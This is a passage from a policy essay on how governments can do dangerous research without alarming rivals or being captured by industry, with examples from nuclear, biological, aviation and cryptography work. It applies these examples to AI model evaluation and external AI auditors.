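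The request could also make foreign governments suspicious, and the agency's expertise cannot prevent that. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened a public encryption standard, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology withdrew the next year. Foreign governments could be as suspicious of a small secret team that studies broken codes under the agency's supervision as they were of the secret germ projects, and they might be right to be.

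### Experts with interests of their own

A government can also have reasons to distrust its own experts. Regulatory capture is when officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. It can happen because their experts came from the industry or hope to work there, or because they have no experts and depend on the industry's briefings.

Research on officials who later join companies gives mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the American financial regulator who left for firms defending accused companies had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because toughness showed skill. What the future employer values seems to matter, since a company wants its patents approved while a law firm wants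 someone who knows how to win.

Attachment to an idea can bias experts, as money can. According to Hirsch and Mathews, Bethe wrote that people at Los Alamos blamed Teller for leading the country into the hydrogen bomb programme on calculations he must have known were very incomplete. Teller had spent years on the idea and wanted it to work. The government also heard from equally distinguished scientists who doubted the design. Truman overruled them, but their technical doubts were right. If the government had hired only Teller's team, it would not have heard those doubts.

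Relying on briefings can be worse than hiring people with a bias. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. During development, Boeing made one of the plane's flight-control systems more powerful, and key officials at the regulator did not know. That system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A former Boeing engineer on the regulator's staff might have been too friendly to the company, but would have known to ask about late changes.

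Frontier AI has both problems, since some British evaluators test their former employers' models and Washington relied on Amazon's warning in June. Suspicion of capture can also deprive governments of experts, as when the American testing centre lost Collin Burns partly because he had worked at Anthropic.

### Making the work less dangerous

Governments can do this work in ways that alarm their rivals less and keep their experts more honest, but no single measure deals with every danger.

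| Safeguard | Rivals' suspicion | Spread of dangerous knowledge | Capture by industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Lower | Higher if methods are published | Lower |
| International staff | Lower | Higher, as more countries learn | Little change |
| Narrow defensive mandate | Lower if outsiders can check | Lower | Little change |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Little change | Little change | Lower, but with fewer recruits |

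Openness works best when a government or company reveals what it is studying but keeps the dangerous methods to itself. Anthropic shared drafts of its lattice papers with outside cryptographers and the American government. More than 20 cryptographers then formed a review group, which said on the day of publication that the attack fell far short of breaking current standards. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, considers that review the important part of the story. The review came too late to stop ten days of rumours, and cryptocurrency prices had plunged by the end of that week, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*. The review group also wants AI companies to report which codes resisted attack and how hard the companies tried to break them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in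 Cryptography*. Those reports would give defenders a lot of information while revealing fairly little to attackers.

The private findings have had no such public review. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than people realise, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He calls this smart and proactive, and it may be, but hardly anyone outside the agency could tell if it made a mistake or favoured one company.

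International staff, like those the 1946 board wanted for its Authority, make it harder for a government to hide an offensive programme inside a defensive one. A smaller step is to invite foreign experts to visit, as France did in 2013 for a review of one of its biodefence laboratories. The NSA could hardly let foreigners review its code-breaking, and international staff also learn whatever the laboratory learns.

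A narrow mandate is easiest to trust when it sets a numerical limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country keep a total of no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection, and international inspectors check the declared laboratories. Finland can therefore make tiny samples of nerve agent without alarming other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention sets no quantities and has no inspectors. A weight limit would be much less useful for germs, because a tiny sample can grow into a large stock, but a government could still promise to study only threats that already exist elsewhere. That rule would have allowed the anthrax vaccine test. It would not settle the argument over the bomblet, which also already existed, so a country would need another rule about building delivery equipment.

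Conflict-of-interest rules can require recruits to sell their shares, stay out of decisions about a former employer and wait before returning to the industry. Strict rules discourage the people a government most needs from joining. Hiring from several rival companies helps, since a former OpenAI researcher has little reason to protect Google.

The same problem affects outside auditors. On 3 December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor has a reason to please the company that chooses and pays it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories,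 the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. A government could pay AI auditors in the same way, but it would need its own experts to recheck their work.
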